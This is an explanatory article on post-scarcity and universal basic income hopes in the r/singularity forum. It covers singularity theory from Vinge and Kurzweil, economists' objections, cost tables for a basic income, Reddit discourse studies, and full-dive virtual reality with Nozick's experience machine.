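# Post-scarcity hopes on r/singularity and in online AI fandom

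## The forum and the ideas it started from

r/singularity is a forum on Reddit, a website where people post links and messages in topic forums ("subreddits") and vote one another's posts up or down. Its four million or so members follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and argue about what it will do to human life. One hope keeps coming up in its threads: machines will soon do most of the work, goods will cost next to nothing, and people will live well without jobs.

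Talk of life after work is scattered among many other kinds of posts on r/singularity. The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, sorted a month of posts in late 2026 by the labels posters had chosen. In the five categories it listed, 31 posts were labelled "AI", 11 "Discussion", 5 "Video" and 20 either "Meme" or "Shitposting". One headline was about a start-up that said it had recreated a safer version of a withdrawn allergy drug in three hours. Another gave a betting market's odds on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the year. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter writer's reading of one month on the forum in about May 2026, describes a thread on basic income that turned into a fight over who would own the machines, and a joke thread in which the AI company Anthropic reached 100 percent of world output in 21 months.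 Under a video of an acrobatic robot, one commenter wanted to see it "doing laundry and folding clothes" instead. Regulars also use their own terms, including FDVR (full-dive virtual reality, a simulated world that reaches all the senses) and FALGSC ("fully automated luxury gay space communism", a half-joking name for a post-work utopia).

The forum was founded on 29 January 2008, long before the current excitement, according to *The Singularity*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme. Its one-line statement of purpose is "Everything pertaining to the technological singularity and related topics", and it gives AI and human enhancement as examples. A longer statement, displayed in spring 2024, added that superintelligence would arrive in the near future and that people ought to act deliberately so that it benefits humanity.

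The forum was small for most of its history. The Hive Index counted about 129,000 people joining from 2013 to 2021. It counted 1.6 million in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and 1.8 million in 2024. The 129,000 is the closest figure to a membership count from before ChatGPT, but it is rough because it omits anyone who joined before 2013 or during 2022. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from a service that monitors Reddit, put the total at 3,809,357 in January 2026, and The Hive Index put it at about 4.0 million in July and again in November. Roughly 85 percent of today's members joined in 2023 and 2024, and growth has since slowed to about 20,000 new members a month.

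A "member" is anyone who has joined the forum with a Reddit account, even if they haven't visited since. According to the news article *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*, Reddit decided to stop displaying member totals and show weekly unique visitors instead. The new count is a better measure of readership, but there are no earlier figures to compare it with.

Three other forums cover related subjects. r/Futurology is a general forum about the future, with AI as one subject among many. r/transhumanism, which had 97,789 members in Notifier's listing, is for people interested in using technology to improve the human body and mind. r/accelerate is for accelerationists, who want developers to build AI as fast as possible. The same listing includes a forum of 30,911 members that appears to be r/accelerate, with a description that excludes "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs". A decel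 is someone who wants AI development slowed.

### Two versions of the singularity

The singularity is a hypothetical time when AI exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The word has been used in roughly this sense since 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

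Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this into the version that spread online. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer might "wake up", a large network and its users might do so together, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

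Those routes lead to two quite different futures, one with superintelligent machines and the other with enhanced humans. Vinge distinguished AI from what he called intelligence amplification, which he thought might well be easier to achieve. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report from a London think tank, Amnon Eden (2016) found three features in every careful account of the singularity: superintelligence, acceleration, and a break in history beyond which prediction fails. But he also found that people used the same word for both futures, and that this confusion had harmed the debate. Writers on the machine version often describe a threat to human existence, while those on the enhancement version usually describe the end of disease, ageing and hunger. A forum member who expects machines to take over all the work, and everyone to flourish as a result, is combining the cause from the machine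 version with the outcome from the enhancement version. That combination may turn out to be right, but it needs its own argument.

The hope for post-scarcity does not come from Vinge. He expected automation to take higher and higher-level jobs, but he saw this "true" technological unemployment as a symptom that the singularity was near and did not treat plenty as the point. Without superhuman minds, he thought, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His paper comes closest to describing a settled golden age when it considers the singularity *failing* to happen, with hardware that grows very powerful but never wakes up. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes if the singularity does happen, and he doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence confined.

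The cheerful strand owes far more to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. In the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* (online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*), he defined the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently alters human life. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, pointed out that this is looser than Vinge's idea, because earlier writers had specifically meant the arrival of machine superintelligence. Kurzweil's idea centers on exponential growth and ends with people merging with their technology.

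Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake where the lily pads keep doubling. When they cover just under 1 percent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. He returns after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, to find the lake completely covered. Kurzweil believed that technology was at a similarly early, harmless-looking stage, and that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His forecast for the 2020s bears directly on post-scarcity. He expected devices built on nanotechnology to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. More than half of the decade has passed, and no such device exists.

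In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil is also optimistic but relies on more familiar technology. He expects AI to find better materials for solar cells and batteries, making energy cheap. Cheap energy then makes desalinated water cheap, which allows farms to move indoors and stack upwards, while 3D printers build houses. In this "era of abundance", the main struggle left to people is for purpose and meaning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do, and the singularity is what might follow from it. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 but the singularity only by 2045, when tiny robots in the bloodstream will have linked human brains to computers.

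Critics noticed early on that these ideas resembled religion, and Know Your Meme records that the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod mocked the singularity as "rapture for nerds". The ideas spread anyway. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* argues that people in Silicon Valley are building the future around Vinge's essay, which hardly anyone outside technology and science fiction has read. It may well be that few members of r/singularity have read it either. Given when most members joined, many must have come because of ChatGPT and learned about the singularity later, if at all.

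### What counts as post-scarcity

Post-scarcity is a condition in which making most of the goods people need takes so little human labour that those goods are free or nearly free. Some goods can still be scarce, and some wishes can go unmet. The low prices must result from production needing almost no labour, so a shop giving away its stock for a day would not be an example.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) traces the idea's popularity in Silicon Valley partly to science fiction such as *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He reports a stricter definition, in which *any* good that meets a human need becomes freely available to all, but does not believe this will happen. To an economist, a good is scarce whenever its price is above zero. By that test, almost everything in a rich country is scarce today, even when the shops are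 full, and Korinek expects this kind of scarcity to last forever. He is surely right, but this is no objection to the weaker definition, since a loaf of bread that costs one cent is nearly free even though it is still scarce in his sense.

Cheaper goods are not the same thing either. Some people in the technology industry expect all prices to collapse, but Korinek answers that only relative prices matter. If the price of an hour of a robot's work falls from ten loaves of bread to one, a loaf then costs ten times as much robot time as before. Wages are prices too, so if machines push wages down faster than food prices, food becomes more expensive for anyone who lives on a wage, even if its price in dollars falls. Korinek thinks this could happen, with computers, robots and human labour losing value while housing, energy and food gain it.

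Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or means test. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly defines it as a regular, unconditional transfer to all members of a society. A government could start one while goods are still scarce, and several have run pilots. The payment affects who can buy goods but doesn't produce any. Abundance wouldn't guarantee a UBI either, since the owners of very productive machines might keep most of what the machines earn. David Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, called him a master of every science except politics and thought the optimistic case failed to convince on this point.

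Bread is the easiest test of the definition. If a loaf sells for $3 and $2 of that pays farmhands, millers, drivers, bakers and shop staff (the numbers are invented), full automation would remove most of the $2. Automation alone would not make bread meet the definition, because the loaf becomes nearly free only if the costs of land, energy, materials and machines fall too. Kurzweil thinks they will, because of solar power and indoor farms, but Korinek's warning about food and energy suggests they may not.

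Houses by the sea would still be scarce. Robots might build them for very little, but they cannot make more coastline, and Korinek expects land to gain value as everything else becomes easier to reproduce. Towers can give more people the view, but not a quiet beach. This is compatible with post-scarcity, because nobody needs a seaside house. But people do need shelter, and perhaps shelter near their families, and there the shortage of land begins to conflict with the definition of post-scarcity.

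A doctor's attention is harder to classify because the phrase covers two goods. One is a correct diagnosis and the right treatment, which software can supply almost without limit. Korinek imagines a period in which doctors act as a "human veneer", passing on what an AI has concluded. The other is half an hour with a person who listens. Some of the demand for human doctors comes from habit, distrust of machines and laws that require a licensed human, and Korinek expects those to weaken. But he thinks people may go on wanting a human therapist, or a human carer for their children, because they are human, even when a machine does the job better. That kind of attention stays scarce because a person cannot give the same half hour to two patients. Machines can't supply it, though people with no jobs might offer more of it.

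Scarcity can also come from law. Korinek gives the example of a patent, which can make a medicine unaffordable even when the pills cost almost nothing to make. Copyright does the same to films and books. Such goods already meet the technical condition for post-scarcity, but people still have to pay for them.

### What a forum can show

Threads on r/singularity show which ideas are circulating, how people word them, and what objections they meet, but they are poor evidence of how many members believe them. Very little research focuses on this forum. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) included it as one of eleven subreddits, described it in a single line, and took the last 500 posts from each. The paper studied companionship and support, so it is of little use on post-scarcity, and the latest 500 posts on any forum will reflect that week's news.

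Most members never write. The Lurk Report's most active topic of the month, robotics, drew 26 posts, a little over 48,000 upvotes and about 8,700 comments. Even if each upvote and each comment had come from a different member, only 1.2 percent of the four million members would have upvoted and about 0.2 percent would have commented. The actual share of commenters is lower, because the same people comment many times. Votes are also skewed, because people reward startling robot videos over careful paragraphs, and Reddit moves popular posts up the page, where more people see them and vote for them.

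The forum's tone is at least as hard to interpret as its numbers. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) compared technology subreddits, including r/singularity, with subreddits on other subjects. The technology forums were more optimistic about AI, but they scored higher on both positive and negative emotion. Part of that analysis relied on software that counts words in preset psychological categories. Such software has no obvious way to detect jokes, such as the thread about Anthropic swallowing the world economy, which is a serious limitation on a forum where a large share of posts are jokes.

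Automatic sorting also makes more obvious mistakes. The Hive Index lists "Hate" and "Tired" among the forum's popular topics, apparently because those words appear in posts, and it files the headline about the allergy drug under "Solution Requests". A search for "UBI" has the same weakness. It will return posts about basic income from hundreds of people, many of them favorable, but it will miss everyone on the forum who has never thought about the subject.

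## The argument that AI will soon bring a basic income and abundance

The hope for a life without jobs rests on a chain of reasoning that people usually shorten to a sentence. In *Achieving post-scarcity in a world of finite resources*, a thread on the discussion site The Motte, the opening poster gave the usual reply to anyone who has lost work to AI: "soon the AI will take everyone's jobs, then we'll all have UBI". The thread dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

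1. AI will soon do nearly all paid work.
2. Output will then become vast and cheap.
3. Governments will have to share it through a UBI, because the unemployed will otherwise revolt or because firms need customers.
4. Soon afterwards, money will hardly matter.

The prediction that abundance will follow a basic income is at least a decade old. Singularity 2045 (2015), an enthusiast's social media account, promised a basic income first and "then everything will be free", because machines would supply "sufficient intelligence for everyone to have everything they need". The account expected that between 2020 and 2025 commentators would start to accept that employment need not last forever. Some did, but neither the basic income nor the free goods arrived in those years.

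*Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, a post on r/singularity from spring 2026, drew about 1,700 points and 418 comments. The poster took the loss of work for granted and asked how people would pay their mortgages when superintelligence "renders hundreds of millions people as unemployable". Altman had suggested giving people a share of AI computing power instead of cash, and the poster compared this to "Let them eat cake", since no bank would accept it. The poster still expected money to matter, so a person can believe that AI will take people's jobs without believing that it will bring abundance.

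*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who expected every job to disappear, leading either to a "universal basic income based socialist/star trek like society" or to a collapse that would make the fortunes of the ultra-rich worthless. In *Universal Basic Income (UBI) Will Soon Be Needed*, a poster on OzBargain, an Australian bargain-hunting forum, argued that people without wages stop spending, businesses cut more staff, tax revenue falls, and the economy spirals downwards unless the government pays everyone.

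### Altman's version and its condition

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offers a more guarded version of the same hope in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and expects automated data centres to bring the cost of intelligence down to nearly the cost of electricity. He writes that with plenty of intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else.

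That is close to the forum's premise about cheap output, but Altman doesn't share the rest of the argument. He foresees "whole classes of jobs going away", yet he thinks people will invent new ones, as they did after the industrial revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would call many of today's jobs fake. He doesn't predict the end of money, and he never mentions a basic income. He says only that a much richer world could "seriously entertain new policy ideas", not that governments will have to adopt a basic income.

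Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the readership of Altman's essay at nearly 600,000 and summed up its apparent thesis as "AI is all upside". This is a little unfair, because Altman wants developers to solve alignment first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated". But he doesn't explain what would make companies or governments follow these recommendations. He mentions good governance only in a three-word parenthesis, though who receives the wealth depends almost entirely on it.

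*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier, more specific Altman essay in which the price of labour "will fall toward zero" and governments tax capital to give ownership and wealth directly to citizens.

### Robots and the word "soon"

A great deal of paid work happens away from the screens where AI does much of its work today. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who started a cleaning service after losing 90 percent of a blog's traffic to Google's AI summaries. "It should be a while before AI replaces me now", the user wrote.

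A commenter in *Where is society heading, is there a plan for a jobless future?*, a January 2026 thread on the technology site Hacker News, replied that manual jobs are safe only while robots cost too much. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research group Epoch AI, extends the argument to all work. Past machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Epoch AI defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that arise. If an employer can always buy another machine instead of hiring a worker, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs, and that may be too little to live on. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes by definition that the machine can do every task and leaves open when such a machine will exist.

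Altman answers that robots will build more robots. People would make the first million humanoids in the ordinary way, and those robots would then run the mines, trucks and factories that produce the rest. One million robots would grow to more than one billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, or in thirty years if it doubled every three. The speed depends on ore, chip factories, power stations and permits, and smarter software helps with some of these more than others.

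Economists also object on the grounds of comparative advantage. Even if AI outdoes people at everything, it makes sense to leave some work to people as long as AI capacity is scarce, because a machine doing one job can't do a more valuable one. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts this for the short term but expects it to stop holding once AI is cheap and capable enough. Altman adds that people are "hard-wired to care about other people", which should preserve some demand for human company. Neither point rules out machines eventually doing nearly all paid work, but they make it much harder to argue that this will happen soon. Forecasts such as *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)*, an optimist's thought experiment about the next two to eight years, depend on that timing.

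### Things robots cannot make more of

The Motte poster challenged the idea of limitless output by imagining that someone asks for BB(15) PlayStations from machines that make everything for free. BB(15) is a number from mathematics so large that the machines could work until the end of the universe without filling the order. Even a much smaller order could tie up the world's factories for decades. The poster argued that somebody would have to ration goods, and that people with that power tend to abuse it.

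Two replies deal with this fairly well. One commenter proposed giving everyone a daily allowance of "AI time". A hot meal would use almost none of it and a spaceship would use a lot, while an infinite order would use an infinite amount, so no committee would need to refuse it. Another pointed out that post-scarcity requires only that people not run into shortages at the levels of consumption they actually pursue, which don't include an astronomically large number of PlayStations such as BB(15).

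The commenter with the allowance scheme saw a harder problem in "genuinely ultra scarce things". There is only one first Elvis outfit, and Long Island has room for a limited number of single-family houses. Robots could make a perfect copy of the outfit, but Korinek observes that people still care about owning the original, partly because its rarity confers status. Someone else in the thread asked why humanity would stay limited to this planet. Asteroids may well solve a shortage of metal, but they wouldn't add land for houses near Manhattan.

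*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, a post on LessWrong, likewise predicts that consumer goods will become far cheaper while land and rent probably stay expensive. Rent is among most tenants' largest bills, so the premise about cheap output would not hold for a large part of their spending.

### Why anyone would pay

The claim that firms need customers suggests that businesses have a reason to want a UBI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) tests this reasoning with a model of firms deciding how much work to automate. Suppose there are ten firms, and replacing one worker saves $30,000 a year but removes $50,000 of spending from the economy (the figures are invented). The firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only a tenth of the lost spending, $5,000, so it gains $25,000 while the ten firms combined lose $20,000.

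In the model, each firm automates until *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost spending, *N* the number of firms, *α* the share of tasks automated, and *k* how fast the cost of further automation rises. A UBI adds the same amount to spending whatever any one firm does, so it raises profits but doesn't enter the equation, and no firm would automate less. Firms as a group would gain from customers with money, but each would prefer that others pay the tax. Those customers also don't have to be the unemployed, since owners can buy from one another, as can their companies.

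Fear of revolt gives governments a more direct motive to pay people, but only enough to prevent unrest. *Something Unfathomable*, another LessWrong post, expects "a token effort to feed people to prevent revolt". A reader commenting on TechSpot's *AI-enabled growth could push universal basic income to $10,000 a month* suggested that future trillionaires could prove their goodwill by having today's billionaires pay fair taxes and wages.

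Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises a deeper objection, that ordinary people will lose their bargaining power once AI can replace human labour. Since the industrial revolution, he argues, governments that wanted strong countries have needed educated and prosperous workers. Workers could strike, and a ruler who lost the army's support could fall. Once machines do the work and the fighting, people can no longer exert pressure by withholding their labour or military support, and they depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. A UBI might then be meagre or never be introduced.

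The best reply is that people could still vote. Politicians look after retired people's pensions even though retired people do no paid work. Laine himself calls democracy the best thing in humanity's favour, but he notes that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. A country that grew rich from AI would also find it politically difficult to pay foreigners.

A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *UBI isn't designed for technological unemployment* adds that wealth from land and capital is easier to share than wealth from skill. A government cannot transfer a surgeon's talent, but it can transfer shares, which pay the same return to whoever holds them. Governments could lease out land and run investment funds that pay everyone an equal dividend. Alaska has done something similar on a small scale since 1982, with a fund built on oil revenue. This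 explains where the money would come from, but not who would make the owners agree. Laine advises securing guarantees while people still have leverage. If he is right, the forum's sequence is backwards, because the mass unemployment that is supposed to force the government to act would also weaken everyone asking for the money.

### What $2,000 a month would cost

In round figures for 2026, the United States has 270 million adults and a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) of $32 trillion. Paying every adult $2,000 a month would cost about $6.5 trillion a year, a little less than the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in 2025. The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay much of the money back in higher taxes, and the payment could replace some existing benefits.

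| | Today | Output triples, payment fixed | Output triples, payment grows with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| GDP | $32 trillion | $96 trillion | $96 trillion |
| Yearly cost | $6.5 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $19.4 trillion |
| Share of GDP | 20% | 7% | 20% |

If output tripled and prices stayed constant, the fixed payment of $24,000 a year would fall from a fifth of output per adult to about a fifteenth. It would become more affordable, but recipients would fall behind the rest of the economy at the same rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends considering a payment indexed to output or capital, which would keep recipients from falling behind but bring the cost back to 20 percent of output. The $10,000 a month in TechSpot's headline, which a former OpenAI researcher forecast, would take slightly more than all of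 today's GDP, or about a third of GDP after a tripling.

An equal payment on its own also leaves the dollar gap between people unchanged. If someone on $20,000 and someone on $200,000 each receive $24,000, they are still $180,000 apart, although the richer person now has about five times as much instead of ten. Any reduction in the dollar gap would have to come from the taxes that fund the payment.

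Growth determines whether a country can afford a UBI, but a legislature would still have to pass one. Congress could refuse to spend 7 percent of GDP on it as easily as 20 percent.

Growth doesn't determine what happens to rents either. A commenter on Hacker News worried in March 2026 that landlords and grocery stores would raise prices. Grocers would struggle to, because a rival can order more bread and undercut them. Landlords in a crowded city are in a stronger position. If eleven households want ten flats, the rent has to rise until one of them gives up, and giving all eleven an extra $2,000 a month doesn't create another flat. How much of the payment ends up with landlords depends on how many homes builders can add and how many people move somewhere cheaper, which a payment not tied to a job would at least allow.

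### Whether money stops mattering

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman has spoken of a "forever deflationary world" in which companies sell intelligence as a utility, like water. If prices keep falling, it seems they could become too low for anyone to notice. Laine, however, argues that money would matter more than it does now.

Laine first argues that talent is hard to buy today, even with a lot of money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. The company started two years before SpaceX, was better funded for most of its history and employs nearly as many people, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Rich buyers struggle to recognise the best people, who are rare and often don't care much about pay. AI workers would remove most of that difficulty, since anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of the best one. People with money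 could then buy results directly, while gifted people without it would lose the usual ways of catching up, such as founding a company or making a discovery. Whoever holds capital when this happens may keep the advantage for good. Laine doubts that politics would undo it, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes the large reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

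Prices would remain too, he thinks, as long as many parties trade, because even an enormous output is finite and somebody has to decide who gets what. Pueyo, in *AI*, an essay on avoiding social collapse, agrees and therefore wants a UBI to last into post-scarcity. Nobody would need to work by then, but anybody might want 50 beach houses, and equal incomes would give people an equal claim on scarce things. A Motte commenter quoted *Manna*, a Marshall Brain story in which "everything is free" but people still use a form of money. Everyone gets 1,000 credits a week, an outfit costs 6 and housing costs 100 to 500.

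Still, Laine concedes much to the optimists. He calculates that American billionaire wealth would have to double 16 times before giving away 1 percent of it would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. His best case resembles a richer, more unequal and very static Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can rise. A forum member could reasonably reply that this is most of what they were hoping for. Money would still matter a great deal for land and political power, though hardly for food or medicine. The same Motte commenter expected two currencies, "toy money" for people on a UBI and "Adult Money" for professionals and owners, and only Adult Money would buy scientific equipment or unrestricted computers.

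### How Reddit talks about basic income

Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson (2023), in *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse*, studied 1.22 million Reddit comments that mentioned UBI, posted by about 340,000 users in 9,827 subreddits. They used GPT-4 to label 10,000 comments as supportive, neutral or opposed, then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. The smaller model matched 61 percent of the labels that one of the researchers had assigned by hand to 95 comments, and it mistook support for opposition, or the reverse, in only six cases. Its labels are accurate enough to show a broad trend but not fine differences.

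Comments supporting UBI outnumbered those opposing it throughout. The average stance grew more negative from June 2016 to March 2019, then more positive until the data ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. When the researchers held the mix of topics fixed and let only opinion within each topic vary, the result matched the real trend almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. When they let only the mix of topics vary, the correlation was 0.13, so changes of subject explain little of the swing. Opinion also shifted within each type of community, and among users who had joined Reddit in the same year. Newcomers still played a part. Later joiners were more negative about UBI, and when only the mix of joining years varied, the correlation was 0.79. Support recovered most in less affluent communities. r/Futurology was among the ten subreddits with the most UBI comments, but r/singularity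 was not.

Liu and colleagues used a language model to extract 122,191 quotes from 5.5 million posts and comments in 288 subreddits, dated 2023 or later, and sort them by theme. The largest group, 44,283 quotes, was about people's own jobs and finances. Only 1,640 were about the role of government, and 28.4 percent of those were about UBI, which is roughly 466 quotes, or fewer than four in every thousand of the total.

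For comparison, a chatbot interviewed 1,058 American adults in August 2025. It asked everyone about government, so the subject came up far more often, in 4,402 quotes. Of these, 8.5 percent were about UBI and 36.2 percent, the largest share, were about regulation. Reddit users who discuss policy are more likely than other Americans to bring up UBI, but most Reddit users discussing AI and work talk about finding or keeping a job, not about policy.

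### Policy and jobs in late 2026

The United States has no national UBI, and technology leaders disagree about whether it needs one. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME". Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* reported in May 2026 that Scott Santens, a longtime UBI advocate, called this "a marketing tactic" to calm people whose jobs are at risk. Meta chose retraining and offered free courses for fibre technicians. Amodei has written that a large UBI would probably be "only a small part of a solution".

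Altman said in an interview on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now prefers collective ownership of computing power or company shares. He had helped raise $60 million for a trial that gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients spent more, but the researchers found no direct evidence of better health or access to healthcare. The trial is weak evidence about a world without wages, because its participants lived in an economy with plenty of jobs.

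The mass unemployment that the argument requires has not arrived. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, from September 2026, still treats full or near-full automation as a future condition under which some form of UBI "may become necessary". Job losses so far are narrower. *Thank Goodness Universal Basic Income Saved the AI Economy* (2026), a satire thanking AI companies for a safety net that never appeared, quotes a real employer who had just cut 75 percent of an engineering team and blamed AI. Covi Franklin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to a steep fall in openings for British graduates and saw little sign of governments planning for a UBI. One firm's layoffs don't show the state of the labour market, and graduate hiring also falls for reasons unrelated to AI. In a widely read essay that Fortune covered in March 2026, Citrini Research warned of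 economic chaos within 18 months, a deadline that runs into the second half of 2027.

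## What members imagine life without work will be like

A basic income would pay for food and rent, but people without jobs would still have to fill their days. A recurring suggestion on r/singularity is full-dive virtual reality (FDVR), which members usually imagine working through a brain interface. In January 2024, one poster on the forum described it as a frequent topic in futurist communities and complained that enthusiasts ignore the obstacles.

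### What full-dive virtual reality would need

People who write about "full dive" want virtual reality that goes beyond a headset, which covers the eyes and ears but still lets the wearer feel the chair. *How close are we to Full Dive VR?* (2021), a post on a gaming company's forum, ruled out headsets and asked about a brain interface with "some kind of nerve block", as in *The Matrix*. The block would keep the user's body still while they moved in the simulation, much as the brain paralyses most of the muscles during dreams.

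FDVR also differs from mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer so that it outlives the body. Someone using FDVR keeps their own brain and body, so they still have to eat and will eventually die.

The equipment would have to read the signals for the movements a person intends and stop them from reaching the muscles. It would also have to produce convincing signals for sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and balance, and compute a world that responds without noticeable delay.

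Brain implants are a long way from producing a simulation that someone could mistake for the world. They are better at reading brain activity than at sending signals in. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its device into a first patient in January 2024, and its 1,024 electrodes pick up enough activity for a paralysed person to move a cursor by thinking. In a trial published in 2021, researchers in Spain placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman, who saw spots of light and could recognise some letters. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres running to the brain. Comparing electrodes with nerve fibres exaggerates the gap a little, because the brain learns to interpret a crude signal. Cochlear implants have only about two dozen electrodes at most, and many deaf people who use them can follow speech, though that is much easier to achieve than a convincing simulation.

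The January 2024 poster thought human testing would cause the longest delay. Surgeons can justify an experimental implant for a patient who might benefit, but most countries would consider it unethical to operate on healthy people for a better game. The poster concluded that FDVR could easily be 50 to 100 years away. Superintelligence could speed up the design of an implant, but it would help less with a trial that has to follow patients for years to see whether the implant harms them.

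*Thoughts on FDVR*, a blog post, calls some of the forum's predictions "rather insane", especially those that combine superintelligence, nanobots and a brain chip. The blogger expects a version without surgery in two or three decades. It would use a better headset, layered sound, a suit that presses on the skin, a device that generates smells, and a floor of moving tiles like one Disney has built. The list includes nothing that would simulate taste or make a virtual wall stop a moving hand. The January 2024 poster preferred force-feedback gloves and a treadmill that works in every direction, and considered this "nearly as good" as full dive. That seems generous, because this equipment couldn't reproduce the experience of eating a meal or falling off a cliff.

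The blogger also noticed that almost nobody outside r/singularity uses the abbreviation FDVR. Searches for it kept leading back to the forum, and the blogger had never heard of a professor working towards it, even as a distant goal. A rival futurist site calls it FIVR. Its administrator wrote in *Virtual Reality (VR) and Full-Immersion Virtual Reality (FIVR)* that the site's date of 2039 came largely from Kurzweil and now looked highly unlikely. Researchers do work on parts of the technology under names such as "neural prosthetics", so the unusual abbreviation isn't evidence against it, but it does suggest that members get their picture of FDVR mostly from fiction and from one another.

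### Simulated mansions

Forum members also hope FDVR might supply things robots cannot make more of, such as land and status goods. A commenter in *Achieving post-scarcity in a world of finite resources* predicted that "post-scarcity will be all in our heads". Everyone could have a mansion and a private jet in the simulation, with no effort and no carbon emissions. The body would live in a cell on "flavourless gruel" while the mind enjoyed a famous chef's steak, from a recording another diner was selling for $10. The economic idea doesn't depend on the comment's ending, a horror joke in which the brain chip turns out to be a parasite.

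A good enough full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) simulation could give everybody the same house by the sea for the price of the computing, if they want it for the view, the sound of the waves and the quiet. If they want it because their grandchildren live nearby, the simulation helps only when the grandchildren log in too. It also cannot provide shelter, so the eleventh household in a city with ten flats would still need a physical home, though it might accept a much smaller one. FDVR would therefore ease the shortage of land by reducing how much people want, and only for those who spend most of their time in the simulation.

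Status is harder to simulate than luxury, because a palace impresses nobody if everyone has one. In a shared virtual world, people would start competing for whatever was still rare, such as first place in a tournament, a plot beside the busiest square, or the company of someone popular. In a private one, the software could supply a crowd of admirers, which would satisfy someone who wants to feel admired but not someone who wants real people to admire them.

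### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this distinction famous in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a machine that could stimulate the brain to give a person any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't really brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality that nobody made. If he was right, a life of perfect simulated experiences would lack something that matters to people.

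The objection is weaker against FDVR than against Nozick's machine. People entering FDVR would know they were in a simulation, which Nozick's users don't. They could also make real choices inside, meet real people and leave. Two friends who met in a simulated café would still be friends, and a novel written there would be a real novel. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar case in his 2022 book *Reality+*. But the objection still applies to the private version, with its simulated admirers and tailored stories. One r/singularity poster thought the majority might "plug in to their perfect worlds" and ignore their boring real ones, and found this "quite scary".

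Another reply is that people refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, which they could now leave. If reality mattered most to people, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave. But 46 percent chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, 87 percent when told they were really prisoners, and half when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

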